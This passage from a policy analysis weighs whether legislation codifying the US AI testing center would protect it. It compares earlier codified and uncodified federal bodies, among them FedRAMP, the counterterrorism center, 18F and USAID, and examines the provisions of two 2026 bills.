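Before codification, agencies often repeated security reviews that another agency had already done. The statute addressed this by creating a "presumption of adequacy", which lets a cloud company use one agency's approval with others, as Covington's *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023) explains. An executive memorandum can encourage agencies to trust one another's work, but a presumption in law is harder to ignore. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023) likewise describes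 pressing agencies to reuse approvals as one of the act's main aims. Congress also established a board for the program and an advisory committee with members from government and industry.

The statute required the White House budget office to issue new guidance. In July 2024, the office used that guidance to rescind the old program and replace it with one that FedRAMP describes as having the same name but "an entirely different set of authority and responsibilities". The executive branch can therefore rebuild a body within two years of Congress writing it into law, as it did here on Congress's instructions.

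The protection is also temporary, because a note in the U.S. Code repeals the FedRAMP sections on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment. Unless Congress renews them, the program will again depend on executive decisions. The House bill to codify the center would also expire after five years.

### The National Counterterrorism Center

Congress moved much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July 2004 the commission investigating the attacks recommended a national center to combine the government's intelligence on terrorism and plan joint operations (Masse, 2004, *The 9/11 Commission and a National Counterterrorism Center*). President Bush created the center by executive order on 27 August, and Congress put it into law on 17 December as part of a much larger reform of the intelligence agencies.

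The body created by the order absorbed the smaller Terrorist Threat Integration Center, which Bush had announced in January 2003. Congress was therefore codifying work that had been under way for well over a year.

Masse (2005), in *The National Counterterrorism Center*, compared the order with the statute for the Congressional Research Service. The body's basic functions were nearly identical in both. The differences concerned its director:

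- **Appointment.** Under the order, the director of central intelligence would choose the head of the counterterrorism center with the president's approval. Under the statute, the president nominates the head and the Senate must confirm the choice.
- **Reporting.** Under the order, the head answered to the director of central intelligence. Under the statute, the head reports to the new director of national intelligence on budgets and intelligence work, but directly to the president on planning joint operations.

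Masse warned that some of these arrangements could cause confusion, but they established in law who the bodies answered to. That question remains open for the AI testing center, whose staff have had to answer to different officials through informal requests. Senate confirmation also gave Congress a regular chance to question the person in charge.

The counterterrorism center had just over 300 staff in early 2005 and about 1,000 by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2018). Its legal status did not ensure that it worked well. After a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed failures across the intelligence agencies, including the counterterrorism center's "inadequate organization".

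### The Digital Service and 18F

The US Digital Service and 18F began in 2014 and brought technologists into government to improve its websites and software. The Digital Service was part of the Executive Office of the President, while 18F was a consultancy within the General Services Administration (GSA) that served other agencies. By its tenth anniversary, 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other public bodies, according to GSA (2024).

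On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an order that "publicly renamed" the Digital Service the United States DOGE Service, keeping its initials (Federal Register, 2025). The order also changed the unit's purpose. *Trump Orders Establishment of the Department of Government Efficiency* (Lostri, 2025) describes the original unit as focused on improving government services. The order told the reorganized body to carry out the president's "DOGE Agenda", named after his Department of Government Efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025). It defined this task as "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity".

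The Digital Service stayed in the White House but lost its old mission. That was a bigger change than either renaming of the center, whose staff went on testing models much as before. For a body without a statute, losing its mission this way may be a greater danger than closure, because outsiders cannot easily tell from the name that the work has changed.

GSA closed 18F in 2025. Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology division, emailed the staff at 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March to say that their office was "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). About 90 people lost their jobs. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) quotes Shedd as writing that the decision had "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both GSA and the administration. 18F's ten years of projects and satisfied customers gave it no legal claim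 to continue.

GSA kept FedRAMP, which had a statute, and eliminated 18F, which did not. This is the closest case here to a controlled comparison, because the same agency ran both under the same administration. Shedd told staff that the technology division would support only work "required by statute and policy" that met the administration's definition of critical and matched GSA leaders' priorities, FedScoop reported.

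The comparison between FedRAMP and 18F is imperfect. Cloud companies and the agencies that buy from them would have complained loudly if FedRAMP had closed, whereas 18F's customers could hire private consultants. Whether a statute required the work was also only one part of Shedd's test. Still, this is direct evidence that officials considered legal requirements when deciding what to cut.

### USAID

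Having a statute did not protect USAID. President Kennedy created the agency by executive order in November 1961 to carry out a new foreign aid law. In 1998 Congress established it as an "independent establishment" outside the State Department.

USAID's statute was a by-product of a larger dispute. Congress wanted to merge two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department while keeping USAID separate. President Clinton threatened to veto the bill, mainly because of a provision on abortion. Congressional leaders then moved the reorganization into a huge spending act, which Clinton signed in October 1998 (Congressional Research Service, *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*).

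The Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* concluded that, because of the 1998 law, the president had no authority to abolish USAID, and that moving or consolidating it would also take an act of Congress. Just Security's *Can President Dissolve USAID by Executive Order* reached a similar conclusion but noted that some of USAID's functions belonged to the president, who had delegated them to the agency through the secretary of state. He could probably take those back without Congress.

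In 2025 the administration cancelled most of USAID's programs, dismissed most of its staff and moved the remaining work to the State Department. By September the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025) was describing the agency in the past tense, while still citing the statute that established it.

The courts did not stop the dismantling in time. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that it had probably violated the Constitution and ordered a partial halt. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Even a final ruling against the dismantling would have come too late to preserve much, because an agency's staff find other jobs and its contractors shut down their projects while a case is pending.

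USAID had an unusually large budget and determined political enemies, so its fate is not the most likely one for a small testing office. But its case shows that an agency can be stopped from functioning even when Congress has made it unlawful to abolish it.

### Staff cuts at bodies that kept their statutes

An administration can also shrink a body without trying to abolish it. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Its statute requires the homeland security secretary to provide "a staff of analysts" with suitable expertise but sets no minimum number. The agency kept its name and legal duties, and in June 2026 Trump gave it a leading role in his order on testing AI models.

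The counterterrorism center went through something similar as part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced plans to cut the office's staff of nearly 1,850 by almost half (ABC News, *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*). Bill Pulte took over as acting director in June 2026 and soon began another round of firings, which sources expected to hit the counterterrorism center hard (Faulders and Schulze, 2026, *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*). By late July he had announced a 30% staff cut across the office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

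*Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) reports that by November the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff to return after these cuts. The article summarizes an NBC News story based on three unnamed people. Most of those he approached had been on loan from other intelligence agencies and had gone back to them. Specialists who leave a small AI testing office for a private company might be much harder to rehire.

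Congress can also repeal or amend what it has codified, but members have to vote on the change in a public bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a bill that would repeal several positions and offices in intelligence law, including an innovation unit. The bill would also change the rules on what the counterterrorism center may do with intelligence about domestic terrorism.

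### How closely do these bodies resemble the center?

Of the codified bodies, FedRAMP is the closest match to the center. It examines private companies' technology from inside an agency that doesn't regulate them, and the cloud industry wanted Congress to make it permanent. The center has comparable support from AI developers. But cloud companies generally need FedRAMP's approval to sell to the government, so they would lose business if it stopped working. AI developers can sell their models without the center's tests, so they have less at stake if it closes, even if their support is sincere.

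CISA resembles CAISI in how it deals with the private sector, since one of its statutory duties is to help the owners of critical infrastructure "upon request". But the directorate CISA replaced was far larger than CAISI, which has about $10 million a year, and closing the directorate would have disrupted many more people's work. The counterterrorism center, like CAISI, draws specialists from many agencies, but Congress wrote its statute in response to the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, and AI has not caused a disaster on that scale.

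In size and staffing, the center looks more like 18F. Like 18F, it depends on a fairly small group of technical specialists whom the government struggles to hire, and a senior official could close it without asking Congress to repeal anything. But the center has an advantage in its outside supporters, who include some of the country's largest companies as well as groups worried about AI's dangers. 18F mostly served other government offices, which can't lobby Congress on a supplier's behalf.

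For all four codified bodies, Congress largely wrote into law what they already did rather than giving them a new role. H.R. 9363 would mostly do the same for the center. Three of the four became law as part of a much larger bill. The exception was CISA's bill, which needed no new money or powers.

The president's support also seems to have helped. Bush created the counterterrorism center before Congress codified it, and the first Trump administration asked the Senate to pass the cybersecurity bill. CAISI's supporters don't have as clear an endorsement, since Kratsios didn't answer Obernolte's question about codifying CAISI.

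## What would a statute protect, and what would it leave exposed?

Either of the 2026 bills would stop a commerce secretary from closing or renaming the center on his own authority. Neither would have kept its director in office in April 2026 or its reports public that June, because the administration would still have controlled both. Congress could add stronger protections, but they have drawbacks, and some could make officials less willing to use the center at all.

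### What each bill would change

The House column describes the substitute that the House Science Committee adopted in June.

| | Now | Under S. 3952 | Under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The commerce secretary can close the center | Only Congress can abolish it | The same, for five years |
| Name and mission | Officials choose both | Fixed name; 17 required functions | Fixed name; duty to measure risks and evaluate AI systems |
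| Location | In NIST, by the department's choice | In NIST, by law | In NIST, by law, with an optional study of a move |
| Leadership | Officials can replace the head | Creates no post | Director with relevant experience; no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Money | Up to $10 million a year | No stated sum | Authorizes $20 million a year but provides none |
| Hiring and pay | NIST's rules | Doubles NIST's quota of special hires to 30 | Up to 15 special hires for the center |
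| Companies' confidential information | Depends on each agreement and on general law | Only the company and the center may see it | No publication without consent; no use in regulation |
| Reports to Congress | None specific to the center | Yearly, on what its consortium contributed | Yearly, on budget, goals, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities |
| Power over developers | None | None | None |

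A statute would protect the center's existence better than its work. A commerce secretary who disliked the center could no longer abolish it by order, but could still leave it with a handful of staff and a few token evaluations. Outsiders would struggle to enforce the center's duties in court, since a plaintiff normally has to show a specific injury and nobody has a legal right to a test report. Congress would have to enforce the law itself, through hearings and the budget.

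The hiring provisions could matter more than they appear to. Like its 2024 predecessor, the U.S. Senate bill would extend NIST's special hiring authority to the end of 2035, but the new hires could work anywhere in NIST. The House bill would reserve its 15 hires for the center and cap their pay at the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000, which is well above most of the salaries in NIST's 2027 budget request.

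S. 3952 does not specify who would run the center or create the position of director. Its only mention of a "Director of the Center" is in a clause that stops Commerce officials from spending the Energy Department's money.

### The two changes of name

If either bill had already been law in June 2025, Howard Lutnick could not have replaced the center's legal name, because Congress would have set it. But neither bill uses the word "safety" in the name. Only the 2024 Senate bill would have preserved that word.

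Lutnick could still have changed the center's priorities. His new emphasis on foreign models fits H.R. 9363, which requires the center to evaluate them. But under S. 3952 he could not have dropped the work on authenticating AI-generated content, because the bill lists it among the center's functions. Congress could go further by requiring the secretary to give its committees 60 days' notice before changing the center's priorities and to explain why. The cybersecurity agency's statute has a similar rule for some internal reorganizations. The objection is that voters elect a new administration partly to change priorities, and a testing office may need to change its own in less than 60 days.

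A statute would have made the clearest difference to the renaming of autumn 2026. The executive order behind it told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" on websites, in reports and in other "non-statutory materials". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order left existing statutes unchanged. A name set by Congress would therefore have remained the center's legal name.

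Officials might have used the new name in public anyway. In 2025 President Trump authorized the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, although its statutory name stayed the same. The order on super intelligence also requires Michael Kratsios to propose a legal definition of the term and starts a review of changes to existing statutes. Wiley expects the laws affected to include the National AI Initiative Act, where H.R. 9363 would put the center. The administration could still have sought a new legal name, but Congress would have had to agree.

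Congress could forbid officials to rename the center, but that would be a poor use of the sponsors' bargaining power. It would also prevent useful changes, and dropping "safety" from the name in 2025 was probably one.

### The director's removal

H.R. 9363 would have the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's head, appoint a director with suitable experience. Collin Burns would presumably have qualified. But an official who can appoint someone can normally also dismiss them unless a statute limits that power, and the bill doesn't limit it. Under the bill, Lutnick could still have dismissed Burns after four days on the White House's instructions.

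The bill also would not have ensured a replacement for Chris Fall, who resigned in July. Its three-month deadline for appointing a director runs from the law's enactment, so it applies only to the first director. Arvind Raman could have kept running both NIST and the center.

A fixed term would not be enough by itself. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. To protect Burns, the law would have needed something like a five-year term during which the secretary could dismiss the director only for misconduct, neglect of duty or inability to do the job.

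A clause limiting when the center's director can be fired might not survive in court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But it kept an exception for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. The center's director would have a better claim to that exception than most agency heads, because the center makes no rules and imposes no penalties. Giving the center regulatory power would weaken the claim.

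Protecting the director from dismissal could also fail in practice, because an administration that distrusted the director could give the center's work to someone else. A protected director with nothing to do would be worse for the center than a replaceable one whom officials consulted. The White House's June order had already put the National Security Agency and other bodies in charge of much of the testing that the center might have led.

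Congress could instead require the secretary to explain a dismissal to its committees 30 days in advance. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have that protection, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving the required notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

### The halt to publication

The U.S. House of Representatives text provides that the director "may" publish evaluations but does not require it, so the text would not have prevented the halt in June 2026. S. 3952 also allows, but does not require, NIST's director to release aggregated information from companies.

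H.R. 9363 would require the secretary to report to Congress each year on new AI capabilities that might affect national or economic security, including ones the director expects in the next few years. If the bill had been in force, the 2026 report would have been due around July, about a month after the halt. But the report would come from the secretary, not the director, and it would not have to include the results of any particular test.

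A stronger clause would require the director to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days of the model's release, without any other official's approval. The director could leave out classified material and details that would help an attacker. Congress has given similar protection to the Energy Information Administration, which produces the government's energy statistics. Its head doesn't need approval for the substance of its statistical and forecasting reports.

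Developers choose whether to give the center their models, and some would stop if they knew that bad results would become public. H.R. 9363's rule against publishing a company's information without its consent would also need an exception. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring full summaries of test results only for models that anyone can download or buy, which the center can test without a developer's help. For other models, it could require only a list of those tested and the test dates. Even that list would have let outsiders see whether testing continued after June.

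### The decisions on Anthropic's models

H.R. 9363 would give the director a place in formal White House discussions of AI policy. That probably would not have helped Fall much in June 2026, because much of the contest over Anthropic's models may have taken place outside any formal process.

The bill's ban on using developers' information to regulate them could even have weakened the center's position. If an export control counts as regulation, the Commerce Department could not have relied on anything Anthropic had shared with the center, and officials would have had a legal reason to keep the center out of the decision.

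Congress could give the center a real role by barring the Commerce Department from restricting a model because of its capabilities until the center had written an assessment. In an emergency, the department could act first and obtain the assessment within seven days. The main objection is that developers might share less with the center if its assessments could lead to restrictions. This requirement would also have to override the ban on using developers' information, at least in these cases.

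The UK institute seems to get much of its influence from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Congress can't legislate that kind of access, even if it gives a director the right to attend meetings.

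### Reporting to the White House

Neither bill would have stopped the White House from supervising the center's staff. H.R. 9363 would leave the secretary free to share control of the center, as Lutnick reportedly offered to do. It would also encourage closer ties by letting the director send recommendations directly to White House offices.

Congress could require the director to report only to the head of NIST, and bar anyone outside NIST from dictating an evaluation's methods or findings. Part of this would be hard to enforce. The White House's request in 2026 was reportedly informal, and staff who want to keep their jobs may comply with such a request regardless of the law. A strict ban on outside supervision could also deprive the center of the prominence and money that some people hope the White House will bring.

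A ban limited to methods and findings would be easier to defend. The White House could still choose which models the center tested first and ask for its advice, but it could not decide the results. Congress could also require that its committees be told of any outside supervision within 30 days. This would not prevent an arrangement like the one in 2026, but members would learn of it without depending on anonymous sources.

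### Could a statute do harm?

Both bills leave room for the center's mission to grow beyond its present narrow form, despite the worry that Congress would freeze it. S. 3952 lists what the center's functions "include", which allows for others. H.R. 9363 lets the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and take other actions needed to measure AI risks. A future director could use either bill to study whether people might lose control of an AI system, or whether hiring software treats applicants unfairly.

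The lists could still narrow the center's work in practice, because required tasks come first when money is short. S. 3952, for example, requires studies of job training and the chip supply. The risk is smaller under H.R. 9363 because most of its duties concern evaluation and security.

For supporters of regulation, the ban on using developers' information is more serious than the sentence in H.R. 9363 that denies the director any regulatory power. That sentence means only that this law doesn't grant such power, and a later Congress could grant it in another law. But developers would hand over material because of the promise that it wouldn't be used, and a later Congress might find it hard to change the rules for what they had already shared. The sponsors could limit the damage by making clear that regulators may still use the same information if they obtain it independently.

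Fixing the center's location in law could also be a mistake. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main aim is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The secretary can now move the center within the Commerce Department, but if a statute placed it in NIST, even that would probably require a new law.

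The protections in H.R. 9363 would also be temporary. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the section would end in December 2031, although its funding authorization would run until September 2032. Once the section expired, the secretary could close the center as easily as now, and opponents could argue that Congress had meant it to end. The confidentiality rules would expire too, so companies might lose that protection for material the center still held. General exemptions for trade secrets would probably cover much of it.

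An expiry date would give Congress a reason to revisit a law that, in a field changing this fast, might look badly out of date by 2031. It would also give the center's supporters the deadline they have lacked. But they would have to persuade Congress all over again, possibly with a hostile committee chair. A required review after five years, with no expiry, would give Congress much the same opportunity at less risk, though Congress finds reviews easy to ignore.

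### What stability is worth

Transformer argues that codification would help insulate the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The first claim is much less well supported than the second, because the administration's interference in 2026 mostly took forms that neither bill forbids.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, expects modest gains from H.R. 9363. He told Transformer that with the larger budget, the center could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Greater stability might also help it recruit, because researchers considering leaving AI companies would have less reason to fear that the center would disappear, though one director's four-day tenure might still worry them.

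Bullock makes a stronger argument for acting early in discussing the Great American AI Act. He says AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will probably have to do most of the regulating, because the states have far less expertise and money. It can't build the expertise it needs in a few months, so it should start now. He accepts that the Commerce Department might do a poor job at first, but thinks it could still be worth having the "statutory bones" of an oversight system ready for when political pressure grows.

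The argument applies only partly to the narrower bills, since neither contains the rules or enforcement that a regulator would need. But they could preserve a staff that knows how to test frontier models, which a later regulator would also need. Bullock expects Congress to act in short bursts after long lulls, probably when something frightening happens. If the office survived the lull, Congress could enlarge it more easily than it could build a new one.

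A statute could also make the center's work more legitimate, especially its work with other countries. H.R. 9363 would expressly let the director share information and exchange staff with similar bodies in other countries, except foreign adversaries. That permission would partly answer Ted Cruz's complaint that officials had made such arrangements without Congress, and make joint testing with the UK institute harder to attack.

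These benefits don't justify every concession, and Bullock thought the Great American AI Act conceded too much by preempting state laws. H.R. 9363 overrides no state laws, but its ban on using developers' information would restrict state regulators as well as federal ones. That ban is the bill's largest drawback, and the sponsors could narrow it without giving up anything else the bill would protect.
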